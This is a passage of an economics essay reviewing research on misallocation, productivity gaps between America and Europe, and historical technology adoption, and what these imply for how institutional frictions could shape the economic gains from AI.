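Suppose one firm produces $50 an hour per worker and another produces $150. If they employ the same number of people, overall productivity is $100. If the more productive firm employs 70% of the workers, overall productivity is $120, and the extra $20 comes from where people work. If the less productive firm employs 70%, overall productivity is $80, because the allocation of workers lowers it by $20.

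Indraccolo applied this to listed companies from 2000 to 2023. In America the second term fell from −32% of total productivity in 2000 to −57% in 2023. In Britain it was −2% in 2023. By this measure workers were better allocated in Britain than in America, but Britain still fell behind. Productivity at the average firm grew by 2.5% a year in America and 0.9% in Britain.

Britain had a larger share of its workers in the least productive tenth of firms than America did, which is a sign of misallocation. But after 2008 workers shifted towards less productive firms more in America than in Britain, so worsening allocation can't explain why Britain lost ground in productivity.

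Most of the British weakness was in TFP. In both countries, capital per worker at listed firms stopped adding much to growth after the crisis. TFP growth at American firms fell from about 2.5% to 1% a year, and at British firms it fell further. The decline was steepest among British frontier firms, the most productive tenth. Their labour productivity grew faster than that of American frontier firms until the crisis, but has since grown more slowly than even that of the less productive half of American firms.

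These results are evidence against one friction, the trapping of workers and capital in worse firms, but only among large companies. The data leave out banks and firms too small to be listed, and they can't be used to track new firms entering or old ones closing. Harbour, the accounting firm from the first section, would not appear in them. The measure also doesn't distinguish a supermarket chain that employs many people because something protects it from one that does so because shops need staff.

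Frictions such as protection from rivals can also slow improvement inside firms, and Indraccolo notes that reforms to how workers and capital are allocated can change how firms perform internally. Several of his possible explanations for Britain's weak TFP are frictions of this kind. British listed companies raise less money by selling shares than American ones, and lenders are reluctant to finance research that offers no collateral. Earlier studies attribute the weakness to poor management, shortages of particular skills and frequent policy changes. Since the vote to leave the European Union, higher trade costs have shrunk the market for new British products. He doesn't measure how much any of these contributed, so the study shows that British firms improved slowly but not which friction, if any, was responsible.

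The evidence for misallocation is stronger in southern Europe. After the introduction of the euro, interest rates in Italy and Spain fell to northern European levels and capital flowed in. Weak financial systems sent much of it to the wrong firms, according to a large literature that Fernald and colleagues cite. TFP in the two countries fell from 85% of the American level in 1995 to 70% by 2018. The supply of new ideas can't explain that fall, since Germany and France had access to the same ideas and kept roughly level with America over most of the period.

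### The euro area after the pandemic

Carpinelli and colleagues tested several explanations for why output per hour rose by 6.7% in the United States but about 2% in the euro area between 2019 and 2023.

One cause was the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. When energy and materials became expensive, European firms used less of them and more labour, which lowered output per hour. Colonna, Scoccianti and Viviano, in *The slowdown of productivity in the euro area and the role of input prices*, find evidence of this in Germany, France and Italy. The effect should fade, and Carpinelli and colleagues report that productivity is expected to return to its earlier trend once firms have adjusted, but that trend was slower than America's.

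They found less support for explanations based on movement between firms and industries. Shifts of activity between less and more productive industries added little to growth anywhere and reduced it in Italy. Carpinelli and colleagues counted only new firms that survived at least a year, since many applications to start businesses never lead to a firm. They found a much weaker revival in America than the surge in applications cited by commentators, and a rising trend in the euro area that had begun before the pandemic.

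In short-time work, the government pays part of workers' wages so that firms with too little to do can keep them. American firms dismissed large numbers of people in 2020, while European firms mostly kept theirs. Short-time work protects workers in a brief recession, but it can also keep them in firms that have no future. Italy's scheme for companies in crisis lasts up to three years and covers firms in insolvency proceedings. This design clearly creates friction, and governments twice tried to abolish the scheme but restored it under political pressure. However, it covered less than 0.5% of private-sector employees in 2023, too few to explain Italy's weak productivity.

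Four years dominated by a pandemic and an energy shock are a poor test of frictions that work slowly. Other evidence suggests that good firms in Europe have trouble growing. Van Ark cites IMF research showing that the average European firm at least 25 years old employs about 10 people, while an American firm of the same age employs about 70. He attributes the gap to rules that apply once a firm passes a certain size, differences between national markets and a shortage of growth finance.

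These obstacles existed before 1995, when Europe was still catching up, so their presence alone can't explain why it stopped. Van Ark argues that they became more harmful as technology changed. Software is expensive to write but almost free to copy, so a $1 million system costs $100,000 per worker in a firm of 10 people and $100 per worker in a firm of 10,000. A rule that keeps firms small did limited harm when growth came from better machine tools, but would do more once growth came from software. This is the most plausible way old frictions could cause a new gap, although van Ark doesn't measure how much of the gap it explains.

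### Frontier firms and laggards

Another account attributes the slowdown to differences between firms rather than between countries. In research for the OECD, Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal argued that the most productive firms in each industry had kept advancing while the rest stalled. If so, technology was still improving, but frictions were keeping it from spreading. The idea is relevant to AI and has shaped much of the policy debate in Europe.

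Economists have proposed several reasons for such a split. Laggards may have become slower at copying leaders, particularly where large companies run on complex software that rivals can't buy. In a theory by Aghion and colleagues, strong firms use ICT to expand into new lines of business until they face another strong firm in every new line. Expansion then becomes less profitable, so the leaders innovate less, and the same competition deters new firms. In De Ridder's account, which stresses intangible capital, a newcomer must spend heavily on its own software before it can match a leader's low costs, and it may never earn the money back.

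Lashkari and Pearce checked whether the split explains the productivity slowdown in American manufacturing. Within each narrowly defined industry, they classed the top tenth of listed firms as leaders and the rest as followers. When they ranked firms by employees or revenue, leaders and followers slowed together, in fast-growing industries such as electronics and in other industries. When they ranked firms by productivity, as Andrews and colleagues had, the pattern looked much more like a split. The most productive firms kept growing, though more slowly than before in the fast-growing industries, and followers accounted for 88% of the slowdown in labour productivity.

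The two results are compatible because the most productive firms are mostly small and don't stay at the top for long, so their progress adds little to national output. Lashkari and Pearce conclude that the divergence exists but doesn't explain the slowdown, which affected large and small firms alike.

A defender of the friction view could reply that frictions kept the best firms small, and that this is why Harbour, for instance, added so little to its industry's output. The strength of this reply depends on how long a firm's advantage lasts. If a firm tops the ranking for one year because of an unusually large order, moving workers to it would achieve nothing. The high turnover at the top suggests that luck and measurement error play a large part. But a firm can also lose its lead because it couldn't expand in time, and the data don't distinguish these explanations.

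The British evidence does not fit the split well. Indraccolo found that Britain's best listed firms slowed more than its weaker ones. Van Ark notes that the leading firms of individual European countries have long lagged behind the best in the world. Part of Europe's problem therefore lies with its strongest firms, and policies that only help laggards adopt existing technology would not address it. Lashkari and Pearce's results cover only listed manufacturers, so services may behave differently.

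### What carries over to AI

The ICT record suggests how fast productivity can diverge between rich countries that have different institutions but access to the same technology. America's lead over Europe grew by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points a year over three decades, and its lead over the euro area's private sector grew by about 2 points a year after 2018. A country that loses ground at these rates ends up 7% to 19% behind after ten years. Frictions caused only part of this divergence, so the figures are closer to an upper bound on their effect than an estimate of it. They are also far below the fivefold gap in Latham-Proença's central scenario for AI.

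That doesn't refute his scenario, because ICT never came close to doing most human work. In the United States, the ICT boom raised TFP growth to about 1.1% a year before it fell back to 0.2%. If AI added ten or fifteen points to growth in the leading countries, a country that missed even a fifth of the boost would fall behind by two or three points a year. The share of the ICT gains that a country missed may be a better guide to AI than the number of percentage points it missed, but economists haven't settled what that share was. The revised figures suggest that Germany and France missed only a small share, and Italy and Spain may have missed nearly all of the gains.

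Part of America's productivity lead came from making digital technology, and the same could happen with AI. Productivity could grow faster in the United States even if every European firm used AI as well as its American rival, because the companies selling the models would be American. Removing frictions on the use of AI in Europe would not close that part of the gap.

The ICT boost faded after about a decade, which gave the euro area a chance to regain some ground. AI's boost may last longer, because AI might improve research itself and so sustain the supply of new ideas. Van Ark mentions the possibility that it will act as an invention in the method of invention. If that kept the leading economies growing quickly, followers would get no such pause, and they would lose more output to their frictions each year.

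The record is least informative about poor countries, because its evidence on frictions comes almost entirely from rich economies with working courts, reliable electricity and educated workforces. South Korea, Poland and China grew much faster than America during the ICT era, despite starting far behind. China and South Korea relied heavily on exports, a route to growth that Andersen fears AI could close.

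## How much output misallocation costs, and when AI would raise the cost

Economists have estimated how much output rich and poor countries lose because workers and capital are in the wrong firms. An influential method, from Hsieh and Klenow's *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (2008), needs only the accounts of individual firms, so economists don't have to identify the rule, tax or bank that keeps workers and capital where they are. Its estimates are very large, though later research has reduced them, in some places drastically.

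### Two firms and a hundred workers

Suppose two firms share 100 workers, and each firm's output, in millions of dollars a year, is:

output = A × √workers

A measures the firm's productivity, which is 2 for the better firm and 1 for the weaker one. Because of the square root, each extra worker adds a little less than the one before, as happens when a firm runs short of space or good managers. If each firm has 50 workers, together they produce $21.2 million.

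At that split, the marginal revenue product of labour, which is what one more worker would bring in, is about $141,000 a year at the better firm and $71,000 at the weaker one. Moving one worker to the better firm therefore adds about $70,000 to total output. Each further move adds less, until the better firm has 80 workers and the weaker one 20. An extra worker is then worth $112,000 at either firm, and output reaches $22.4 million. An economy that stays at 50 workers in each firm produces 5% less than it could.

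Hsieh and Klenow use the same reasoning. In an efficient economy, the marginal revenue product is equal across firms, so its spread measures the loss from misallocation. To cover both labour and capital, they use "revenue productivity", a firm's revenue per unit of the two combined. A firm that makes shoes cheaply should grow, and as it sells more shoes their price falls, until the firm earns no more per unit of input than its smaller, less efficient rivals. If it still earns more, something is probably keeping it too small.

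When firms' productivity and revenue productivity both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the loss has a simple formula:

log of TFP lost = (σ / 2) × variance of log revenue productivity

σ is again an elasticity of substitution, but here it measures how readily customers switch between rival firms' products. Hsieh and Klenow set it at 3. If the standard deviation of log revenue productivity is 0.3, its variance is 0.09, and the industry loses 0.135 on the log scale, or 13% of the TFP it could have. Doubling the standard deviation to 0.6 quadruples the variance and raises the loss to 42%. The loss grows much faster than the spread, so small differences between firms reduce TFP very little.

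### What AI would do to the two firms

AI could change the two firms' productivity in several ways. The table compares an economy in which each firm must keep 50 workers with one in which workers move freely.

| | A of better firm, weaker firm | Best split of workers | Output when frozen ($m) | Output at best split ($m) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2, 1 | 80, 20 | 21.2 | 22.4 | 5% |
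| AI doubles only the better firm's A | 4, 1 | 94, 6 | 35.4 | 41.2 | 14% |
| AI doubles both | 4, 2 | 80, 20 | 42.4 | 44.7 | 5% |
| AI lifts the weaker firm to the other's level | 2, 2 | 50, 50 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 0% |

If AI doubles only the better firm's productivity, output rises by 67% in the frozen economy and by 84% in the free one. The frictions are unchanged, but the loss they cause rises from 5% to 14% of potential output, because an extra worker would now add four times as much output in the better firm as in the weaker one. If AI doubles both firms' productivity, the loss stays at 5%. If AI only helps the weaker firm catch up, the loss disappears, since the workers are already where they should be.

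Misallocation therefore matters more under AI only if AI widens the gaps between firms. If AI mostly helps weak firms, as optimists hope, it would become less important for workers to move, even without government reform. But in the trials described earlier, the gaps widened among both the Kenyan business owners and the startups, because those already doing well gained most.

One exception is a firm that overtakes another. Suppose the workers begin at the best split, with 80 in the better firm, and AI then raises the weaker firm's A from 1 to 4 while the other's stays at 2. One firm is still twice as productive as the other, but most of the workers are now in the less productive one. If nobody moves, the economy loses 20% of its potential output. A startup built around AI that overtakes an established company could create a loss of this kind.

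The frozen economy still gets most of AI's benefit in this example, a gain of 67% rather than 84%, because the firm that AI improves already produces two thirds of the output. In the accounting industry from the first section, AI improved only one firm in a hundred, and freezing the workers reduced the gain by far more.

The loss also depends on how quickly extra workers become less useful as a firm grows. If output rose with the 0.8 power of the number of workers instead of the square root, the frozen economy would lose 14% of its output before AI and 28% after AI doubled the better firm's A. σ matters so much in Hsieh and Klenow's formula for a similar reason. When customers switch easily between rival products, a good firm can grow a long way before its price falls, so keeping it small wastes a lot of output.

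### What the method finds

Hsieh and Klenow compared manufacturing plants within narrow industries in India (1987–1994), China (1998–2005) and the United States (1977–1997). In the latest year for each country, a plant at the 90th percentile earned 5.0 times as much revenue per unit of input as one at the 10th in India, 4.9 times in China and 3.3 times in the United States.

| | TFP gain if revenue productivity were equal in every plant | TFP gain if the spread shrank to the American level |
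|---|---|---|
| China | 86–115% | 30–50% |
| India | 100–128% | 40–60% |
| United States | 30–43% | – |

Hsieh and Klenow rely mainly on the smaller figures, which compare China and India with America. American data also contain errors and differences between plants that the model leaves out, and the comparison removes whatever part of these is common to all three countries. On this basis, misallocation accounted for about half of the TFP gap between Chinese and American manufacturing, and about a third of the gap between India and America. If firms also invested more because their capital had become more productive, a 30% gain in Chinese TFP would eventually raise manufacturing output by 67%.

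Raising σ from 3 to 5 increases the estimated gain from full equality from 87% to 184% in China in 2005, and from 128% to 230% in India in 1994. Other research finds values between 3 and 10, so Hsieh and Klenow's choice of 3 keeps their estimates low.

In China, state-owned plants had 41% lower revenue productivity than private ones, which is consistent with subsidies having kept them running. But ownership, age, size and region together explained less than 10% of the spread in revenue productivity across plants in China, and less than 5% in India.

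Estimates of change over time are harder to link to policy. In China, better allocation added about 2% a year to manufacturing TFP between 1998 and 2005, while the state was giving up much of its role in industry. India abolished compulsory industrial licences in 1991, a reform that *Eliminating the Productivity Drag* (Li and Noureldin, 2024) cites as an example of how to improve allocation. Yet Hsieh and Klenow's estimate of what India could gain by matching American efficiency rose from about 40% in 1991 to 59% in 1994. Reforms may take longer than three years to work, but a later study that followed Indian plants until 2013 found no clear trend.

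The most widely quoted estimate of recent change comes from the IMF. Li, Maggi and colleagues (2024) applied a refined version of the method to firms, including service firms, in 20 economies and found that allocation had worsened in most of them between 2000 and 2019. The rise in misallocation reduced TFP growth by 0.6 percentage points a year. Li and Noureldin calculate that productivity would otherwise have grown 50% faster. Over 19 years, the loss adds up to about 11% of output.

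The IMF economists attribute most of the increase to the same process that raised the loss in the two-firm example. Some firms' productivity grew much faster than others', and labour and capital were slow to follow. Li and colleagues found no systematic evidence that policies had become worse. Existing frictions caused larger losses as the productivity gap between firms widened. AI could increase the loss from misallocation in the same way, without any new rule or tax.

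About 30% of the drag came from economic activity shifting towards sectors with more measured misallocation, mainly services. In China, this shift accounted for 60% of the drag. But inputs and output are harder to measure in services, so part of the increase in measured misallocation may be measurement error.

Li and colleagues find that the United States improved its allocation over the same period, which added 0.8 points a year to TFP growth. Among the listed companies in Indraccolo's comparison with Britain, however, American allocation got worse. *Productivity Shocks and Input Misallocation* (Luparello, 2026) cites work by Ruzic and Ho on American manufacturing from 1982 to 2007. Measured misallocation rose by 29% under standard assumptions but fell by 13% when the researchers let profit margins and returns to scale differ between industries. These studies cover different firms and years,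 so they don't all contradict each other. But economists disagree about whether allocation is improving even in the best-documented economy, so an estimate of 0.6 points a year for 20 countries must be very uncertain.

### Why the spread can overstate the loss

Differences in revenue per unit of input can come from bad data, technology or bad luck, and reallocating workers would not fix any of these.

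One of these is bad data. A plant's accounts may value its machines at what they cost 20 years ago, or its manager may fill in a survey carelessly. Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2020), in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, found a way to detect such errors. Suppose a plant has true revenue of $10 million, but its accounts always show $5 million too much, so it looks unusually productive. If the plant doubles its inputs and its true revenue doubles, recorded revenue rises from $15 million to $25 million, or by only 67%. If the plant instead looked productive because customers wanted more of its goods than it could make, its recorded revenue would double too. So if revenue tends to grow more slowly than inputs at the plants with the highest revenue productivity, errors must explain part of their high measured productivity.

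The correction reduced the potential gains from reallocation by 20% in Indian manufacturing and by 60% in American manufacturing. In the uncorrected data, American plants appeared to produce three fifths of their potential output in 1978 and a third in 2013, which would have made American allocation worse than India's. In the corrected data, the American share declined modestly but stayed above two thirds. Bils and colleagues conclude that better allocation raised American manufacturing productivity by 10% to 50% relative to India's in all but one year.

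Their correction catches errors that add a fixed amount to the accounts but misses errors proportional to a plant's size, so the true gains could be smaller still. They also mention research by Rotemberg and White on how statistical agencies clean data. The US Census Bureau replaces missing or implausible answers with estimates, while India's agency may not, and that difference alone could make American plants look more alike than Indian ones.

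The spread may also reflect choices that no government could improve on. For David and Venkateswaran (2019), a central policy question is whether the differences come mostly from efficient sources, such as the cost of installing new equipment, or from distortions. *Wedges* (Bergquist, Lashkari and Verhoogen, 2026) separates "technological" wedges, which would remain even if a perfectly informed planner ran the economy, from "distortionary" ones. For example, a firm that spends money this year on training staff or finding customers temporarily has lower revenue per worker than its rivals, but a planner would still want it to spend the money because most of the return comes later.

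AI could create many wedges of this kind. During the early dip of the productivity J-curve, the method would classify a firm rebuilding its work around AI as a low-productivity firm with too many workers. If half an industry reorganised while the other half waited, measured misallocation would rise even if every firm had decided sensibly. An increase in the spread during the early years of AI would therefore be weak evidence that frictions had become more harmful.

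Risk has a similar effect. A firm may buy a machine in January and lose its largest customer in June. It then has too much capital for that year, although the purchase was reasonable at the time. Luparello measured how much of the spread arises this way among manufacturers in Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland and Romania between 2000 and 2017. Luparello's model splits each firm's revenue productivity into a part the firm could foresee when it chose its staff and equipment and a part that appeared only afterwards.

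Shocks that came after firms had committed themselves explained about 20% of the spread for capital and 5% for labour. A surprise that raised a firm's revenue productivity by 1% raised the marginal revenue product of its capital by 0.92% relative to the cost of that capital. For labour, the rise was only 0.19%, because firms passed much of the gain or loss on to their staff through pay. The model's figure for materials such as steel or flour isn't evidence, because it follows from the assumption that firms choose materials optimally.

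By this estimate, bad luck explains less than half of the spread. Some of the shocks may not have been surprises at all, since a firm with a favourable shock in one year tended to have another the next. Luparello suggests that lasting differences in profit margins could explain this pattern. For capital, the share of the spread due to shocks rose from about 15% before the Great Recession to 22% after 2010, so risk seems to matter more in turbulent times. If AI made it harder to predict which firms would do well, it would add to the spread due to shocks, and easier credit or looser licensing wouldn't remove that addition.

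### What happens when firms grow by chance

These studies of firms' accounts all depend on a model of how firms produce, and an error in the model can look like misallocation. The gain from moving workers depends on what an extra worker would add at each firm, but accounts show only the average per worker. A builder with cranes and a few skilled operators, for example, can earn much more revenue per worker than one with hand tools and many labourers. Yet an extra worker might add the same amount at both, in which case moving workers between them would gain nothing.

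Researchers can learn what an extra worker or dollar adds by studying firms that grew by chance. In Ecuador, the government awards some public building contracts by lottery. *Misallocation in Firm Production* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2026) uses tax records to follow about 9,000 construction firms through more than 18,000 of these lotteries between 2008 and 2015. Winners quickly increased their sales, staff and purchases. The effect peaked after about six months and faded by month 14. If workers and materials had been badly allocated, an extra dollar of inputs should have produced much more in some winning firms than in others.

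Sales rose 1.15 times as much as costs on average, and this ratio barely differed between large and small firms. Carrillo and colleagues estimate that the industry lost 1.6% of its potential to misallocation. Differences between firms accounted for 1.0 percentage points of this loss, and firms in general producing too little accounted for the other 0.6. When they instead assumed that every firm had constant returns to scale, so that doubling its inputs would double its output, they estimated a loss of 66% from the same data. Most of the apparent misallocation in this industry seems to have come from that assumption.

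The estimate isn't precise, and a small share of the statistical simulations produced much larger losses, though mostly below 7%. It also covers only one industry, and only firms that entered the lotteries, so it leaves out builders who had no hope of public work and people who never managed to start a firm.

Experiments with very small businesses in Sri Lanka point to a larger loss. De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff gave grants to randomly chosen owners to invest in their businesses. Majerovitz and David Hughes later used the results to measure how much returns on capital differed between firms, in a study described in Majerovitz's *Using RCTs to Answer Macroeconomic Questions*. The average return was 8% a month, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, so many owners would have gained nothing from more capital while others would have earned far more than any bank charges. Moving capital to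 where it earned most would raise the output of these firms by 22%.

Hsieh and Klenow's method gives 34% for the same firms, so the experiment lowered the figure by about a third, whereas in Ecuador it eliminated nearly all of it. Majerovitz counted only differences that were predictable from what was known about each business before the grants, such as its profits and its owner's schooling. Bad luck therefore doesn't inflate the estimate, and including differences that couldn't be predicted from those facts would raise it.

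The Sri Lankan firms were tiny, and people with good ideas but no savings may find it very hard to borrow. The Ecuadorian firms were established enough to appear in tax records and compete for government contracts. This difference is consistent with the idea that misallocation is worst among the smallest firms in poor countries, but the studies also cover different trades and use different methods, and two cases are too few to confirm it.

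### The range that survives

| Study | What it covers | Gain from better allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and Klenow | Manufacturing in China and India, if they matched America | 30–60% |
| Bils and colleagues | America's advantage over India in manufacturing, after correcting for some errors in the data | 10–50% |
| Majerovitz | Capital among very small Sri Lankan businesses | 22% |
| Carrillo and colleagues | Ecuadorian construction firms in public lotteries | 1.6% |

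The estimates that hold up to criticism range from about 2% to about 50%, and the top of that range is probably too high for most countries. Bils and colleagues still found a large loss in India after correcting for errors in the data, but they assumed that plants in the same industry use the same technology. In Ecuador, that kind of assumption made the difference between an estimate of 66% and one of 1.6%. The two estimates based on chance events are both 22% or less. Neither comes from a rich country, so figures for America and Europe still depend on assumptions about technology.

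The totals could also be too low, because these methods compare firms within an industry. They leave out workers who are in the wrong industry, and AI may require many people to change industries. They also take existing firms as given, so they miss the companies that licences or lack of credit prevented from starting, and the improvements that protected firms did not make.

Misallocation does much more harm when it makes less productive firms larger than more productive ones. Fattal Jaef (2025), in *Rank Reversal and the Productivity Losses from Resource Misallocation*, studied firms in 17 countries and found that removing all distortions would raise TFP by 50% on average. The gain would be only 14% if the distortions still penalised productive firms but never reversed the size ranking in this way. In the two-firm example, giving the better firm 65 workers instead of 80 lowers output by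 about 1%, but giving it 20 and the weaker firm 80 lowers output by 20%.

The rank correlation between firms' size and productivity is about 0.75 in advanced economies and 0.25 in developing ones. In a developing economy, AI is therefore more likely to improve firms that are already too small. In an advanced economy, it would more often improve firms that already employ many people, so the gains would depend less on workers moving between firms.

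A larger loss from misallocation isn't always a reason for reform. Ghatak and Mookherjee (2025), in *Misallocating Misallocation?*, argue that distortions often come from market failures, such as lenders who can't tell good borrowers from bad, rather than from government policy. In such an economy, a policy can make people better off while worsening the allocation of production. For example, a subsidy that keeps poor farmers from ruin in a bad year may also keep them on unproductive land. Bergquist and colleagues add that frictions interact, so removing one while others remain can lower output.

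If AI doubled the spread of marginal revenue products across firms while workers and capital stayed where they were, the formula implies that the loss on the log scale would quadruple. The potential gain from moving inputs between firms would rise from 1.0% to 4% in the Ecuadorian industry and from 22% to about 120% among the Sri Lankan businesses. The formula becomes less reliable when gaps are this wide, but it suggests that AI would make misallocation a serious problem mainly where it is already substantial.

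Workers and capital do eventually move. Li and colleagues estimate that after productivity gaps between firms widen, allocation takes 9 to 11 years to recover halfway to its normal level. They attribute about a third of measured misallocation to these temporary lags and two thirds to lasting features of a country's markets and institutions. The extra loss from a single burst of AI progress would therefore fade after a decade or two if the leading firms kept their lead. If the lead kept passing from firm to firm, as it did among the American manufacturers in the last section, workers would often reach a firm after it had lost its lead.

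Continuous AI progress would keep opening new gaps before the old ones had closed. If AI opened gaps worth 1% of output every year, and workers and capital closed half of each within ten years, the accumulated loss would settle at about 15% of output. If they closed half within five years, it would settle at about 8%. Li and colleagues have some evidence that resources moved faster in the United States than in most other countries when differences between firms widened. Two countries with the same AI but these different speeds of adjustment, five years and ten, would remain about 7% of potential output apart permanently. That gap is large by the standards of ordinary economic policy but very small compared with the fivefold gap in Latham-Proença's scenario.

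## What delayed earlier technologies in some countries

Telephones, tractors and computers reached some countries decades after others, and many countries still use them far less. The same machines were on sale in places with very different laws, governments and firms, so their history can help show whether institutions affect how soon and how fully a country adopts a technology.

### Arrival and use over two centuries

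Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, tracked 25 technologies, from the spinning mule of 1779 to the internet, in 139 countries. For each country, they estimated the adoption lag, counted from the year of invention, and the intensity of use once the technology had arrived.

Both estimates come from a curve that shows, for instance, the number of telephone lines in a country relative to its income, year by year. The curve climbs steeply and then flattens, with much the same shape in every country. It is further to the right where telephones arrived later, and it flattens at a lower level where people use them less. Because the comparison allows for income, a country half as rich as another doesn't count as a weak user merely for having half as many telephones.

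The average lag was 42 years, but it shrank enormously over time:

| Technology | Invented | Average lag in years | Typical intensity of use, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning mule | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 71% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Car | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Mobile phone | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
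| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

Adoption lags fell faster in the rest of the world than in the West (here, 17 rich countries including Japan), so arrival dates converged. But the gap in intensity of use widened. On Comin and Mestieri's trend line, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 at about 55% of the Western intensity, and one invented in 1980 at about 25%.

The estimates for individual technologies do not follow the trend exactly. The widest gaps are in cars, tractors and harvesters, all invented between 1885 and 1912. Computers and the internet have spread more evenly than those machines, which is mildly encouraging for AI. But the typical country still uses these newer technologies about half as intensively as the West does.

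Shallow use of new technologies greatly widened the income gap between countries. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a model of growth, the gap widens 2.9-fold over that period, about three quarters of the actual increase. Late arrival accounts for half of the widening in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, when arrival dates were converging, the gap kept growing because of differences in use. If intensity of use had stayed at pre-industrial levels, relative incomes in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

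Andersen objects that many countries never finish adopting a technology. This history fits that objection better than Latham-Proença's assumption that poorer countries will automate late but just as fully.

The data don't show why some countries used new technologies less intensively, and Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain it. Their measure of intensity combines the effects of taxes, lobbying by people whom a technology threatens, missing roads and scarce credit. Their estimates of adoption lags also assume that every country's adoption curve has the same shape. They dropped about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise, mostly where the data began too late to show the curve bending. Economists have had to study what happened inside firms to find out whether institutions were responsible.

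### American owners in European workplaces

European shops, warehouses and other heavy users of computers didn't match the productivity surge of their American counterparts after 1995. One explanation is that computers are more useful in America because it has tougher competition, lighter rules or a larger market. Another is that American companies manage themselves in a way that suits computers. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *Americans Do IT Better*, separated these explanations by studying American-owned workplaces in Europe, which face European laws and serve European customers.

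The study began with more than 11,000 British workplaces outside finance, from 1995 to 2003. The most useful comparison was between American-owned workplaces and those owned by other multinationals, since companies that expand abroad are probably better than average. In industries that use information technology (IT) heavily, a 10% larger stock of IT per worker was associated with about 0.5% higher output per worker in American-owned workplaces and about 0.1% in those of other multinationals. American-owned workplaces had no such advantage with buildings, machinery or materials, or in industries that used little IT. The difference is therefore unlikely to come from American owners charging higher prices or moving profits to Britain on paper, because either would have made all their inputs look more productive.

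American companies might still have bought the British workplaces that were already good with computers, so Bloom and colleagues looked at workplaces that changed hands. Before the takeover, those that Americans went on to buy got no more out of their IT than those that other companies bought. Two to three years afterwards, the American-bought workplaces got more out of their IT, while the others got about the same as before. This delay would be expected if the new owners first had to reorganise the work. But the sample is small, with only 261 observations from before a takeover, and a before-and-after difference this large would turn up by chance about one time in ten.

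The British data contained nothing on management, so the researchers collected their own. In 2006 their interviewers telephoned managers and asked open questions, such as how the firm promotes people, without saying that they were scoring the answers. The researchers matched the scores with accounts and computer counts for 720 firms in seven European countries. Firms that scored higher on hiring, promotion, rewards and dealing with poor performers got more from their computers. After the researchers accounted for this, the American advantage in using IT fell by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Other parts of management, such as setting targets and monitoring production, made less difference, and the education of the workforce didn't explain the result.

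They estimate the effect on whole economies in three steps:

extra growth = extra return on IT × growth of IT per worker × share of the economy that relies on IT

For each 1% rise in IT per worker, American-owned workplaces gained an extra 0.037% in output per worker. IT per worker was growing by 22% a year, so this added about 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the industries that use IT heavily. Those industries employ about half of all workers, so the gain across the whole economy was about 0.4 points. American productivity was growing at least 0.8 points a year faster than Europe's at the time, so the American way of using IT would account for about half the difference.

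That last step assumes that American firms had the same advantage at home as in Britain. Management practices were also not randomly assigned, and the researchers scored each firm only once, so good people management could be a marker for something else that American parent companies bring. Still, the study gives strong reason to doubt that location alone held European firms back, because firms operating under the same European rules got very different results from the same machines.

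European institutions may still have contributed to the delay by shaping how European firms were run. Across the countries in the survey, Bloom and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between flexible employment law and good people management. Earlier work by the same group, summarised in the World Management Survey's *Original Papers*, found poor management more often where competition was weak and where family firms passed control to the eldest son. If institutions did affect management in this way, a rule that protects established firms could slow a new technology years later, because their managers never had to learn how to reorganise. But a correlation across a few countries can't separate the effect of employment law from that of other differences between countries such as America and Italy.

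### Police computers and Italian managers

American police departments allow a comparison within a single country, where no competitor can drive out a badly run department. Departments spent heavily on computers in the 1990s, and Luis Garicano and Paul Heaton used data on nearly all of them from 1987 to 2003 to test whether this helped solve crimes. Garicano describes the results in Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?*

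Some departments introduced computers together with CompStat, a system that began in New York. Staff recorded where each crime took place, and commanders had to answer for the pattern in their own precinct, sometimes in front of their peers. The clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that police solve, rose by 3.2 percentage points in departments that adopted the full package but did not improve in those that bought computers without it.

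Before the software existed, Jack Maple, a transit police lieutenant, marked crimes in crayon on 55 feet of wall maps of the New York transit system. William Bratton, the police commissioner, later promoted him to run the crime-mapping system. Other departments could have copied the method, but many bought the same computers without adopting it. A working method can spread slowly even when no licensing or dismissal law restricts it.

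However, departments chose whether to adopt CompStat, and an energetic new chief who adopted it might also have raised the clearance rate in other ways. The police also compile their own clearance figures, and a commander who has to defend them in public has a reason to make them look good. Following departments over 16 years helps account for differences that never change, such as the size of a city, but it doesn't solve either problem.

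Italy, where labour productivity stopped growing in the mid-1990s, is the most discussed national case. In *Diagnosing the Italian Disease*, Pellegrino and Zingales (2017) tested common explanations by comparing industries. For example, if inefficient government were to blame, industries that depend heavily on government should have suffered most. They found no evidence that inefficient government, trade or protective labour laws were the cause. Their results suggest that productivity stalled because Italian firms failed to take full advantage of ICT, which they attribute largely to firms not choosing and rewarding managers on merit.

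In the account Silicon Continent reports, Italian owners' choices made sense because a loyal manager may be worth more to an owner than a talented one where courts enforce contracts poorly and business runs on personal connections. Favouring loyalty did little harm while firms were buying better machine tools, but a great deal once they needed managers who could reorganise around software.

An old institution can therefore do new damage when technology changes. Van Ark makes a similar argument about rules that keep firms small. The evidence from Italy is weaker than the evidence from American takeovers, because no one has observed an Italian firm switch from loyalty to merit in choosing managers and then gain more from its computers. Italy also differs from its neighbours in many other ways, and industry comparisons can rule out only some of these differences as explanations.

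### Entry, dismissal and firm size

Laws can also delay a technology more directly by keeping new firms out of a market, making it expensive to change a workforce, or placing heavier burdens on firms above a certain size.

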